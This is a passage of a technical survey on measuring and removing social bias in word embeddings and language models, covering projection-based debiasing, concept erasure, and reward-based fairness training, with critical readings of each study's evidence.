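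Even a high correlation may not be enough to choose between two versions. If both measures follow a normal curve, a correlation of 0.9 puts about one pair of versions in seven in the wrong order, and a correlation of 0.5 puts one in three. All this takes far more work than testing one finished system, so it is worthwhile only for a team that expects to compare many versions. That team still has to test the version it releases.

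## Removing measured associations from word embeddings

A developer who has measured an association can try to remove it from the finished vectors, discourage it during training, or edit the training text. Editing the vectors is the most direct approach because it subtracts the quantity the developer measured.

### Subtracting a gender direction

The best-known method comes from Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016). They scale every vector to length 1, so that the dot product of two vectors equals their cosine similarity. They then take ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", subtract one vector from the other in each pair, and use the first principal component of the ten differences as the gender direction, g. The absolute value of a word vector's dot product with g, |w · g|, averaged 0.08 over 327 occupations.

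The main version of the method, hard debiasing, then has two steps:

1. Neutralise. From every word that is not gendered by definition, subtract the component along g, then rescale the vector to length 1: w becomes (w − (w · g)g) / |w − (w · g)g|.
2. Equalise. Average the two vectors of each gendered pair and remove the average's component along g, which leaves a vector ν. The pair's new vectors are ν + √(1 − |ν|²) g and ν − √(1 − |ν|²) g, so they differ only in gender.

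In a two-dimensional example, the first axis is g, with positive values for female, and the vectors are (0.6, 0.8) for "nurse", (0.8, 0.6) for "she" and (−0.6, 0.8) for "he". Neutralising "nurse" gives (0, 0.8), and rescaling gives (0, 1). The average of "she" and "he" is (0.1, 0.7), and removing the first coordinate gives ν = (0, 0.7). Since √(1 − 0.49) is about 0.71, equalising moves "she" to (0.71, 0.7) and "he" to (−0.71, 0.7).

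| | cos(nurse, she) | cos(nurse, he) |
|---|---|---|
| original | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| after neutralising | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| after equalising | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Neutralising alone overshoots here, because "he" happens to have more in common with "nurse" on the second axis. (With only two dimensions, every neutral word ends up at (0, 1) or (0, −1). With 300 dimensions, 299 remain to tell the words apart.)

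The method requires a list of words that are gendered by definition. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked 218 from dictionary definitions and trained a classifier to find more, which gave 6,449 in a vocabulary of 3 million. The classifier had an F1 score of only 0.63, and each mistake either strips a word such as "waitress" of its gendered meaning or leaves a stereotype in place. Equalising pairs such as "grandfather" and "grandmother" also deletes real differences in meaning, since only "grandfather" is also used as a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation". A softer version of the method transforms the embedding to shrink the gender components of neutral words while changing the dot products between words as little as possible, but it removed fewer stereotypes.

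Hard debiasing reduced stereotyped analogies, as its designers intended. Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 analogies for "she" and "he" to be stereotypes before debiasing and 6% after. The completion of "he is to doctor as she is to" changed from "nurse" to "physician".

### Adding a penalty to the training loss

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, wanted to avoid the separate classifier and to keep gender information available for fields that need it, such as medicine. Their GN-GloVe reserves the last coordinate of each vector, w(g), for gender and tries to keep gender out of the others, w(a). Training minimises

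J = J_G + 0.8 J_D + 0.8 J_E

J_G is GloVe's ordinary loss. The other two terms are

J_D = −|sum of w(g) over male words − sum of w(g) over female words|
J_E = sum of (v · w(a))² over neutral words

J_D pushes words such as "father" and "mother" to opposite ends of the reserved coordinate. In J_E, v is the average difference between male and female words in the remaining coordinates, recalculated at the start of each pass through the data. A neutral word whose w(a) has a dot product of 0.3 with v adds 0.8 × 0.3² = 0.072 to the loss, and halving the dot product reduces this penalty to 0.018. Because training also has to keep J_G low, some association usually remains. The average gender component of occupation words was 0.080 in ordinary GloVe, 0.052 in GN-GloVe and 0.019 after hard debiasing.

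GN-GloVe distinguished definitions from stereotypes better than GloVe did. In a test of which of four word pairs best matches "he" and "she", GN-GloVe picked the pair that differs by definition, such as "waiter" and "waitress", 97.7% of the time, against 80.2% for GloVe. But GN-GloVe's training had used most of these definitional pairs. On 40 questions built from the two pairs not used in training, GN-GloVe scored 75% and GloVe 57.5%.

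A similar penalty works inside a language model. Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, trained small recurrent networks, an older type of language model, with an extra loss term

L = λ‖NB‖²

The rows of N are the input vectors of neutral words, and the columns of B are the main directions of the differences between gendered pairs. The squared norm adds up the neutral words' squared components along those directions, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Unlike most researchers working on embeddings, Bordia and Bowman then checked the text the model generated. For a million generated words, they computed each word's log ratio of co-occurrence with female and male words within ten words on either side. The table gives the average size of this ratio and the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text).

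| Training text | No penalty | Best λ | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.74; 62.6 | 0.63; 62.8 | 0.84; 62.6 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.70; 67.7 | 0.61; 67.8 | 0.74; 69.6 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.51; 118.0 | 0.34; 116.2 | 0.62; 120.6 |

A light penalty reduced the bias with almost no increase in perplexity, but a heavy one made the generated text more biased than it was with no penalty. Bordia and Bowman attribute this to instability, though the Penn Treebank model's perplexity gives no evidence of it. The improvement also depends on the counting method. With a second method, which counts all the surrounding text and gives nearby words more weight, the average bias fell on WikiText-2 but rose at every λ on the other two corpora. Bordia and Bowman warn that their models probably contain bias their measure cannot detect.

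One reason may be that the penalty applies only to the input vectors, and the rest of the network can still learn the association. *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function* (2019) therefore penalises bias in the model's output, so that training adjusts the whole network.

### Changing the text

Counterfactual data augmentation doubles the training text by adding a copy in which "he" becomes "she", "mother" becomes "father", and so on. If "nurse" occurs 80 times near "she" and 20 times near "he", the enlarged text has 100 of each. *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (2020) describes a variant that swaps the words with a probability of 0.5 instead of adding a copy. It also pairs male and female first names so that they can be swapped. Both methods make every context of "he" about equally likely for "she". This removes stereotypes from the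 counts, but it also removes facts, such as that it is usually women who get pregnant.

Swapping words from a list also produces nonsense. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, found that a widely used list turned a woman's "Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" into a man's "Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy", and that the list lacked "himself" and "herself". They trained a language model to write the swapped versions instead, and then trained word2vec on short biographies treated by each method. The WEAT effect size for jobs was 0.31 with the original text, 0.08 with the best-known list and −0.11 with their model. They count their model's result as an improvement, although it is further from zero than the list's. All three scores could be due to chance. With 11 stereotypically female jobs and 9 male ones, random divisions of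 the words give effect sizes with a standard deviation of about 0.45, so even the original text showed no clear bias on this test.

Another option is to remove gender from the text instead of balancing it. In *From Inclusive Language to Inclusive AI*, Bartl and Leavy (2024) took a corpus of 250 million tokens and replaced "he" and "she" with "they", and 91 nouns such as "fireman" with neutral ones such as "firefighter". They trained word2vec on the original and the rewritten text, and also applied hard debiasing to the original vectors. They report that rewriting reduced the bias in all five gender tests and that hard debiasing nearly eliminated it in four of them. But they appear to base this on the raw test statistic, although their table labels the scores as Cohen's d, yet some are close to 3. For science and arts, the statistic fell from 0.20 to 0.19 with rewriting and to about zero with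 hard debiasing, while the effect size in the same table rose from 0.86 to 1.04 with rewriting and 1.18 with hard debiasing. This can happen because the effect size is divided by the spread of the scores, which debiasing also shrinks. Anyone who evaluates debiasing by effect size alone could conclude that it had increased the bias.

### What Gonen and Goldberg recovered

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, asked whether the bias was really gone from vectors that had gone through hard debiasing or GN-GloVe training. They removed words that are gendered by definition, and labelled each remaining word male or female by its component along the "he" minus "she" direction in the original vectors. They then tried to recover the labels from the debiased vectors in several ways:

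- They had an algorithm sort the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two clusters, without seeing the labels, and counted how many words landed with their own gender.
- They trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and tested it on the other 4,000.
- They counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had a male label, and correlated this with the word's original bias.

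| Experiment | Hard debiasing: before | after | GN-GloVe: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clustering accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| correlation with neighbours, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| correlation with neighbours, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

("Before" for GN-GloVe means ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same text.)

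Guessing would give 50% in the first two rows, so both methods left most of the information in place. Gonen and Goldberg also ran WEAT with male and female first names. After each method, the names were still associated with career versus family, mathematics versus arts, and science versus arts, with p below 0.05 in all six tests. The highest p-value was 0.047, for science versus arts after hard debiasing.

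Bartl and Leavy's experiment partly supports this. A classifier recovered the original labels with 98% accuracy from the original vectors, 96% after rewriting and 100% after hard debiasing. The clustering results are odder, at 66%, 64% and 93% respectively. The initial 66% suggests that the clusters in the original vectors followed some division other than gender, so the jump to 93% doesn't show that hard debiasing added gender information.

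Some of what the classifier recovered isn't stereotype. The most male words on Gonen and Goldberg's list include "rookie" and "training_camp", and the most female ones include "bra" and "breastfeeding". A classifier can sort many such words by topic, and any useful embedding should keep "rookie" near "training_camp". The 88.88% overstates how much bias a developer could sensibly remove. But Gonen and Goldberg's practical worry applies either way. A résumé screener trained on past hiring could learn to favour words typical of men's résumés, and generalise to words near them in the embedding, without using a gendered word.

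### Why the neighbours stay in place

For two vectors of length 1, the cosine splits into a part along the gender direction and a part from all the other dimensions:

w · v = (w · g)(v · g) + the dot product of the remaining parts

Neutralising removes only the first term, which is usually tiny. For two occupations with the average gender component of 0.08, it is 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064. Even between strongly gendered words, similarities change little. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" both have a component of 0.3 and a cosine of 0.60. Subtracting the product of their components, 0.09, and rescaling gives 0.51 / 0.91 = 0.56. If "captain" has a component of −0.3 and a cosine of 0.10 with "nurse", the result is (0.10 + 0.09) / 0.91 = 0.21. "Nurse" is still much closer to "receptionist" than to "captain", because texts about nurses and receptionists share many other words. Gonen and Goldberg write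 that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but does not determine it.

The formula for WEAT shows why the result depends on the gender words in the test. If all vectors have length 1, the gap in the numerator of d equals

(mean of X − mean of Y) · (mean of A − mean of B)

where each mean is now an average vector. If A and B consist of equalised pairs such as "she" and "he", their means differ only along g. Neutral target words have no component there, so the gap is exactly zero. First names also differ in other directions, which hard debiasing leaves alone. Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018), in *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, removed the "himself" minus "herself" direction from GloVe vectors, including those of the names. The gap between the 2017 lists of male and female names on work and family words shrank by only 37.5%. With a longer list of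 baby names it shrank by 66%.

### Removing everything a linear classifier can find

One response is to remove more directions and let a program find them. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) train a linear classifier to predict a word's gender label from its vector, remove the direction the classifier relies on, and repeat with a new classifier until none does better than guessing. They call this iterative nullspace projection (INLP). After 35 rounds on GloVe, a linear classifier's accuracy had dropped from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten learned directions lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions defined by the differences between hand-picked word pairs lowered it only to 80.7%.

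INLP also passed several of Gonen and Goldberg's tests. The male and female words no longer formed separate clusters, and the three WEAT tests with names were no longer significant. But a small neural network could still recover the labels with 85.0% accuracy, and the correlation between a profession's original bias and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that some of this correlation is harmless, since "chemist" will stay close to other scientific words that were originally male-biased.

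Later work found that removing one well-chosen direction is enough to hide gender labels from linear classifiers. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removes the direction between the average male-labelled and female-labelled vectors. This hid the labels about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the nearest neighbours of random words less, but INLP had better WEAT scores.

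*LEACE* (2023) proves why this works. A linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the groups have the same mean vector. The main step of the proof is short. With any convex loss, such as the cross-entropy that most classifiers minimise, the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's mean. If the means coincide, the classifier gives the same answer at both, so it might as well ignore the vectors. LEACE then makes the means equal with the smallest possible average squared change:

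r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of all the vectors and W whitens them, giving every direction equal variance. P keeps only the directions that covary with the labels (one direction when there are two groups), and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula subtracts the resulting vector from x.

Linear erasure makes the mean vectors of the labelled groups equal. If the WEAT target sets are those same groups and all the vectors have the same length, the WEAT gap is then zero for any attribute words. In practice, a WEAT list contains only a few words from each group, and their means can still differ. WEAT is also a poor check on linear erasure, because it measures the same kind of difference that the method removes.

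The guarantee has limits. If two female-labelled words are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two male-labelled words are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both groups have a mean of (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing. Yet multiplying each word's two coordinates gives 1 for the female words and −1 for the male ones, which identifies every label. Even a linear classifier can get three of the four right by labelling a word female if its coordinates add up to more than 1. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns convex losses, not accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly points out that when group means are equal, a linear score can still be informative as measured by AUROC, which is how often the score ranks a member of one group above a member of the other.

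Gender information can also survive within subgroups. If the vectors for female nurses lie to the right of those for male nurses, and the vectors for female surgeons lie equally far to the left of those for male surgeons, the overall means for women and men can be equal even though gender is easy to predict within each profession. Ravfogel and colleagues address this by training each round's classifier on people from a single profession. They caution that the protection depends on training data that resemble the data the system will be used on.

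Nonlinear methods aim to remove the information that linear methods leave. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports removing gender almost completely from GloVe. Gender is harder to recover when the method keeps fewer dimensions, so stronger erasure leaves less room for other information. According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (October 2026), developers have had to choose between linear methods with proven guarantees and nonlinear methods that work better in experiments but offer few guarantees. The paper proposes a neural network that makes the new vectors statistically independent of the attribute while preserving as much other information as possible. Under stated conditions, its guarantees apply to the whole population, which a developer can only approximate with a finite sample.

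All of these methods remove whatever predicts the labels, so the result depends on what the labels mean. Ravfogel and colleagues took their labels from the "he" minus "she" direction, which does not separate stereotypes from facts. A method that worked perfectly with such labels would remove the association with women from "breastfeeding" as thoroughly as from "receptionist".

### What debiasing costs

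By the usual benchmarks, debiasing costs very little. The figures below are rank correlations, multiplied by 100, between cosines and people's ratings of how similar two words are:

| Method | Ratings | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| hard debiasing (word2vec) | WordSim-353 | 54.5 | 54.1 |
| GN-GloVe | WordSim-353 | 62.0 | 62.8 |
| INLP (GloVe) | SimLex-999 | 37.3 | 48.9 |
| gender-neutral text (word2vec) | WordSim-353 | 71 | 71 |

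GN-GloVe was slightly less accurate than GloVe on a standard set of analogies (68.9% against 70.8%). The large gain with INLP is surprising, and *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* treats it as an open question. These benchmarks mostly test ordinary words whose vectors debiasing hardly changes, so they would miss damage to words for which gender matters, for example in a medical text.

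In *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings after SCM-based intersectional bias mitigation*, Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) examined how debiasing for combinations of race and gender affects the quality of word embeddings. They built a vector for each combination by adding the vectors of a race term and a gender term or by joining them end to end. They then removed directions for warmth and competence rather than a gender direction. According to a theory in social psychology, people judge all social groups along these two dimensions. They tested linear projection, which subtracts a vector's component along such a direction, and partial projection, a more cautious version. They also tested subtracting the same vector from every word's vector.

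They used two measures of quality. The coherence test ranks the groups' similarities to warmth and competence words before and after debiasing, and correlates the two rankings. The analogy test gives the share of analogies that the debiased vectors complete correctly. The results below average the two ways of combining terms:

| Embedding | Coherence: linear | partial | Analogies: linear | partial |
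|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.9985 | 0.9996 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GloVe | 0.9986 | 0.9993 | 12.2% | 8.7% |
| ConceptNet Numberbatch | 0.9982 | 0.9985 | 14.1% | 12.5% |

(Numberbatch also draws on a database of facts about words.)

Kocadag and colleagues conclude that debiasing works for combined identities and largely preserves the embeddings' structure, with a modest loss on analogies. The evidence for this is thin, because they give no analogy scores for the combined vectors before debiasing, so nobody can tell how much of the low scores is due to debiasing. Scores in word2vec and GloVe were higher for race or gender alone (19% and 24% in GloVe, against 11% for combinations), but that compares different words, not the same words before and after debiasing. They also paired the combinations at random without checking that the pairs made sense, so many of the analogies may have had no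 good answer.

The coherence scores are even harder to interpret as a sign of success. The method is supposed to weaken the groups' associations with warmth and competence, and the test checks whether the ranking of those same associations has changed. A correlation of 0.998 may mean that debiasing did little damage, or that it had little effect of any kind. Kocadag and colleagues do not separately measure how much bias they removed, which a developer would need to know to decide whether the reduction justified any damage.

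## Rewarding a text generator for lower measured bias

Debiasing a model's vectors changes what it writes only indirectly, if at all. A developer can instead score the text as the model writes it and use the score as a reward. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021) tried this with GPT-2 in *Mitigating Political Bias in Language Models Through Reinforced Calibration*, aiming to make its text politically neutral. The original model continued the prompt "I want to talk about marijuana, because" with an argument for legalisation. When the prompt described a woman called Amy as a Republican, it wrote that she would vote for Hillary Clinton.

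### A reward based on 500 political words

Liu and colleagues extracted 250 liberal and 250 conservative words from news articles. Each time GPT-2 chooses the next token, their method measures how far the text so far is from every listed word w:

dist(w) = −log(softmax(h) · emb(w))

Here h is the hidden states, the numbers GPT-2 has computed from the text up to that point, and the softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. The vector emb(w) represents the listed word in GPT-2's embedding layer. A larger dot product means a smaller distance. For example, a product of 0.05 gives a distance of 3.0, and a product of 0.01 gives 4.6.

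Let L be the sum of the distances to the liberal words and C the sum of the distances to the conservative ones. The basic reward is

D = L² + C² − |L − C|

The first two terms grow as the text moves away from each list. The third penalizes text for being closer to one list than to the other, which makes the reward similar to WEAT, whose association score is also a difference between a word's closeness to two lists. Unlike the WEAT statistic, D uses no target words or cosines, does not divide by a standard deviation, and includes squared terms.

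Those squared terms turn out to matter most. With 250 words on each list, some possible values are:

| Average distance to liberal words | Average distance to conservative words | L | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 4.0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 4.2 | 3.8 | 1,050 | 950 | 2,004,900 |
| 4.4 | 4.4 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 2,420,000 |

The text in the second row is closer to the conservative words, yet it gets a higher reward than the balanced text in the first. For a fixed total distance, L² + C² is smallest when L and C are equal, and once they differ by more than 2, the increase in L² + C² exceeds the penalty. If the code averages the distances instead of adding them, the differences are small enough for the penalty to work as intended. In both cases, the surest way to raise D is to move the text away from all 500 words.

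### Keeping the text close to GPT-2's

The original GPT-2 produces the text on which the method calculates D, so Liu and colleagues multiply D by the ratio of the token's probability after the adjustment to its probability before. If the adjustment doubles a token's probability, its D counts twice. At each token, the method then takes 15 small steps to maximise

λR − KL

where R is the weighted reward and KL is again the penalty for drifting from the original model. The weight λ starts at 0.6 and adapts. For the word reward, it halves when KL reaches 0.04 and doubles when KL falls to 0.01. All this happens during writing, so nobody has to retrain GPT-2 or have access to its training data.

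As published, this KL averages over the original model's probabilities, whereas the usual penalty averages over the trained model's. It therefore penalizes the trained model less for using words the original would hardly ever use. For example, if the adjustment raises one token's probability from 0.001 to 0.02 and shrinks all the others in proportion, this KL is 0.016, well below the upper limit, while the usual version is 0.041.

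Liu and colleagues also tried a second reward, because bias may not lie in single words and a poor word list can worsen the result. A classifier uses GPT-2's hidden states to estimate the probability that the text is conservative. The reward for each token is the negative logarithm of the more likely side's probability. It is 0.69 when both sides have a probability of 50% and 0.11 when either side has a probability of 90%. The method takes a weighted average of this reward over the current token and the five before it, with less weight on earlier tokens.

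### What the judge and the raters found

To test both rewards, Liu and colleagues had GPT-2 continue prompts containing first names, American states or political topics. A third model, the judging classifier, rated each text from 0 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). They define indirect bias as the distance between the ratings for one option, such as male names, and the ratings for all options together. They also recruited 170 people, who each rated eight paragraphs from 1 to 7 without knowing which method had produced them.

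| Method | Indirect bias | Bias seen by raters | Readability | Coherence with the prompt | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original GPT-2 | 1.313 | 4.72 | 4.33 | 4.35 | 28.72 |
| replacing listed words | 1.170 | 4.38 | 3.81 | 4.20 | 41.29 |
| word reward | 0.631 | 4.15 | 4.46 | 4.46 | 63.67 |
| classifier reward | 0.339 | 4.25 | 4.93 | 4.55 | 62.45 |

(The paper's text gives 4.25 as the raters' mean for the word reward, but its table gives 4.15. The second method swaps each listed word for a similar one, using a political version of GN-GloVe.)

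The word reward cut the automatic measure of indirect bias by 52%, but the raters' bias scores fell by only 0.57 points on a scale with a range of six. The classifier reward cut the automatic measure by 74%, but the raters found its text no less biased than the text from the word reward. Simple word replacement barely changed the automatic measure, yet it achieved 60% of the improvement that raters saw with the word reward. All three drops in the raters' scores are statistically significant, but the automatic measure is a poor guide to their size.

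The automatic measure also appears unstable. The original GPT-2 has an indirect bias of 1.94 for topics in one of the paper's tables and 0.78 in another. That difference is larger than the reduction of 1.04 that Liu and colleagues report for the word reward on topics. With the word reward, indirect bias even rose for electoral topics, from 0.70 to 0.93, and for social topics such as abortion, from 0.84 to 1.16. A low score also does not mean the text is neutral, because indirect bias would be zero if GPT-2 wrote equally liberal text about every state. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure does not show the direction of the bias.

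The high perplexity figures are probably a poor measure of writing quality. Liu and colleagues measured perplexity with small language models trained on the original GPT-2's output, so any text unlike that output gets a high figure, even if it is better. In a separate test of the classifier reward on prompts with first names, perplexity rose from 27.88 to 53.40 at the lowest strength, where indirect bias had fallen by only 0.06. Raising the strength ninefold raised perplexity by only 3 more points. The raters found the text from both rewards at least as readable as the original.

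### Avoiding politics, and learning from one set of articles

Rewarding a model for avoiding political words can make it evasive. Someone who asks about immigration may get bland text that mentions neither side's arguments, which would lower indirect bias because bland texts resemble each other. The raters' coherence scores did not fall, which is somewhat reassuring. But the raters judged whether the text fitted the opening words, and a text can fit a prompt about immigration without discussing immigration policy.

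The other weakness is that the classifier that evaluates GPT-2's output comes from the same news articles as both word lists and the classifier that guides GPT-2. The articles are from ten outlets, including CNN, the *New York Times*, Fox News and Breitbart. Liu and colleagues labelled each article by its outlet's leaning, so a *New York Times* article about the weather counts as liberal. The evaluating classifier separated liberal from conservative articles almost perfectly (an F1 score of 0.984), which suggests that it may partly rely on the outlets' styles, although the researchers had removed the outlets' names.

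The two classifiers have different designs, but they were trained on the same labels from the same source. Text that one classifies with low confidence is therefore likely to get low confidence from the other, regardless of how a reader would judge it. This may explain why the classifier reward scored so well with the judge but no better than the word reward in the human ratings. The human ratings are the only held-out measure in the study, so they should count for more than the other measures.

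### Why WEAT itself is an awkward reward

Nobody appears to have published a text generator trained with WEAT or SEAT as its reward. One obstacle is that a reward has to distinguish one response from another, but WEAT scores a model's vectors as a whole. All the responses a model writes between two updates would get the same score, so the reward could not be used to favor some over others. A developer could train new vectors on a large sample of the model's writing and run WEAT on those, but the entire sample would still get one score. Adding the association to the loss and adjusting the vectors directly, as the penalties for embeddings do, is simpler.

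Researchers use these tests to check models after other kinds of debiasing. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) reports that its method lowered BERT's SEAT effect size from 0.621 to 0.183 for gender and from 0.716 to 0.237 for race. In the same comparison, adding gender-swapped text to the training data raised the gender score to 0.722. Because SEAT was not the training target, the low scores are more informative than scores on the target would be, but the problems with using SEAT on BERT remain.

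### REFINE-LM and equal answers

*REFINE-LM* (Qureshi, Es-Sebbani and colleagues, 2024) rewards a model for not preferring either of two people when it has no reason to. It uses questions from UnQover, an existing bias test, such as "John got off the flight to visit Mary. [blank] was a senator." The text does not reveal who the senator was, so any preference comes from the model.

The score corrects for two irrelevant influences. To cancel the effect of word order, it averages the probability of each name over both orders of the names. To cancel a general preference for one name, it subtracts the probability of that name when the sentence says "was never a senator". Suppose the averages are as follows:

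| Answer | "was a senator" | "was never a senator" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Mary | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.05 |

The bias score is half the gap between the two differences, (0.25 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.15, and the reward is −0.15. The highest reward is zero, which the model gets if it gives both names the same probability in every version. It also gets zero if it always answers "John" with a probability of 0.9, whether or not the sentence contains "never". The correction for popular names is sensible, but it means the maximum reward does not guarantee equal probabilities for the two names.

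Qureshi and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and train a small extra layer that adjusts the probabilities of the model's top 8 or 10 tokens. Measured bias fell sharply in all six main models. Gender bias fell from 0.234 to 0.024 in BERT, from 0.287 to 0.032 in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and from 0.119 to 0.037 in Mistral 7B.

These figures come from the same family of measures as the reward. The gender test used names not used in training, and the tests for ethnicity, religion and nationality used new contexts, such as sitting on a bench. The results therefore show that the layer works on new questions of the same form. Qureshi and colleagues leave tests on other bias benchmarks to future work and warn users not to treat the method as proof that a model is unbiased.

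The layer also seems to flatten probabilities in general. For a sentence about Robert and April, one of whom was an accountant, RoBERTa's original top answers were "He" at 0.445 and "She" at 0.237. Afterwards, its top five answers were all between 0.127 and 0.177 and included "Both", which does not fit the sentence.

On a multiple-choice reading test, the models' first answers were about as accurate with the layer as without it. Qureshi and colleagues report equal accuracy for the top three and top five answers as well, but their table contradicts this for most of the models. In Llama 7B, the right answer was among the top five 94% of the time without the layer and 76% with it. This drop matters because they recommend that applications draw on several top answers to even out any remaining bias.

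### Fairness rewards in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods mostly score whole responses with another language model or a reward model trained on its judgements. *Multi-Reward GRPO Fine-Tuning for De-biasing Large Language Models* (2025), which deals with discrimination in a Chinese context, raised a fairness score for Llama 3.1 from 0.74 to 0.93. *BiasGRPO* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) describes its reward in more detail.

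They collected 2,930 sentences from three bias benchmarks, grouped them into sets of four, and had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet pick the most and least biased sentence in each set. They used these choices to calculate a score between 0 and 1 for every sentence, then trained a small RoBERTa model to predict the scores. To check the model, they compared its scores for 1,000 texts with the "identity attack" scores from Perspective, an automatic tool for rating comments. The rank correlation was 0.47, the highest of the six scorers they tried, but at that level the model and Perspective order about a third of text pairs differently.

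They used this reward to train Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same prompt, usually four in this study, and training compares each response's reward with those of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the rewards are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, the mean is 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. Reddy and colleagues consider this well suited to reducing bias because the model can learn even from four biased responses, as long as one is less biased than the others. But dividing by the standard deviation hides the size of the differences, as it does in the effect size d, so when the responses are nearly alike, small errors by the reward model can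 determine which ones training favors.

Average toxicity fell from 0.029 to 0.014 on one set of prompts and from 0.028 to 0.020 on another. Reddy and colleagues also used BBQ, a benchmark of questions about stereotypes, to measure how often the model correctly answered that it could not tell. This rate rose from 27.5% to 31.2%, still below the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. With groups of eight responses, it reached 37.8%.

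BBQ was one of the three benchmarks that supplied sentences for the reward model, so it is not a held-out measure here. A second reward model, based on human labels, produced almost the same gain on BBQ (to 31.0%), so the gain does not depend on labels from language models. On Llama 3.2, however, every training method tested made BBQ scores worse.

Some responses raise the same worry about evasion as Liu and colleagues' reward. When prompted with a social media post claiming that there was a jihadist in the White House, the trained model replied that it had a friend who used to be in the US Army. Reddy and colleagues consider this change of subject desirable. They point out that accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, did not fall, but that test does not measure whether a model engages with a difficult topic.

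A separate reward for helpfulness can counter evasion. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), a language-model judge rates political bias from 1 to 5, where 3 is balanced. A rating of 3 earns 4 points, a 2 or 4 earns 2 points, and a 1 or 5 earns 1 point. The same judge rates the response's helpfulness for up to 3 points. Liu and colleagues' reward has no comparable helpfulness component, so a model can raise it without answering anything.

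Commercial developers use related rewards. Since early 2024, Anthropic has used reinforcement learning to move its Claude models towards written traits, some of which concern political even-handedness. Its *election safeguards update* describes the same approach ahead of the American midterm elections. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that the company concedes there is no agreed definition or measure of political bias.

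Automatic graders can also rate evasive answers as even-handed. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares two graders of even-handedness, one based on Claude and one on GPT-5. Their scores differed most on Meta's Llama 4, and a manual check found that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded neutral but did not do what the user had asked. A model trained on such a grader's scores could learn to write evasive answers.

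Developers can also use the same kind of score to create bias. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) trains models on responses that a reward model selects. In one setting, responses are scored for conservative minus liberal arguments, and the developer chooses whether the reward model picks the response with the highest or the lowest score.

*Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) aims to make decisions fairer without changing the generator. The generator reasons through a decision several times, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and a reward model gives less weight to the biased chains of reasoning when the system combines the results. The study reports fairer decisions that are at least as accurate as before.

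*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) instead constrains the training of the reward model. The simplest version caps the difference between demographic groups in the average probability that the model assigns to people's preferred response. On American census data about employment, the largest difference fell from 0.037 to 0.007, and accuracy rose from 87.7% to 88.9%. Choi and colleagues also prove that fairness in the reward carries over to a generator trained on it with a KL penalty.

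But a reward model is fair in this sense if it agrees equally well with the annotators about every group. Choi and colleagues give the example of a question about whether Alice or Bob is better at maths, with "unknown" as a third option. If annotators consistently chose stereotyped answers to such questions, a reward model could meet the constraint by scoring those answers higher.

### When the scorer is biased

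A reward model can introduce bias even when it wasn't designed to measure or change bias. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) audits models that rate the quality of generated images, including PickScore, ImageReward and HPS, which were all trained on human preferences. Developers use such models to train image generators, select the best images and compare systems.

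An image generator starts from random noise, and different noise produces a different picture. Abdel Magid and colleagues kept the generators' weights fixed and adjusted the noise step by step to raise the reward. When the reward was PickScore, the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual rose by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. The prompts were innocuous, such as one for a photo of a woman holding a phone.

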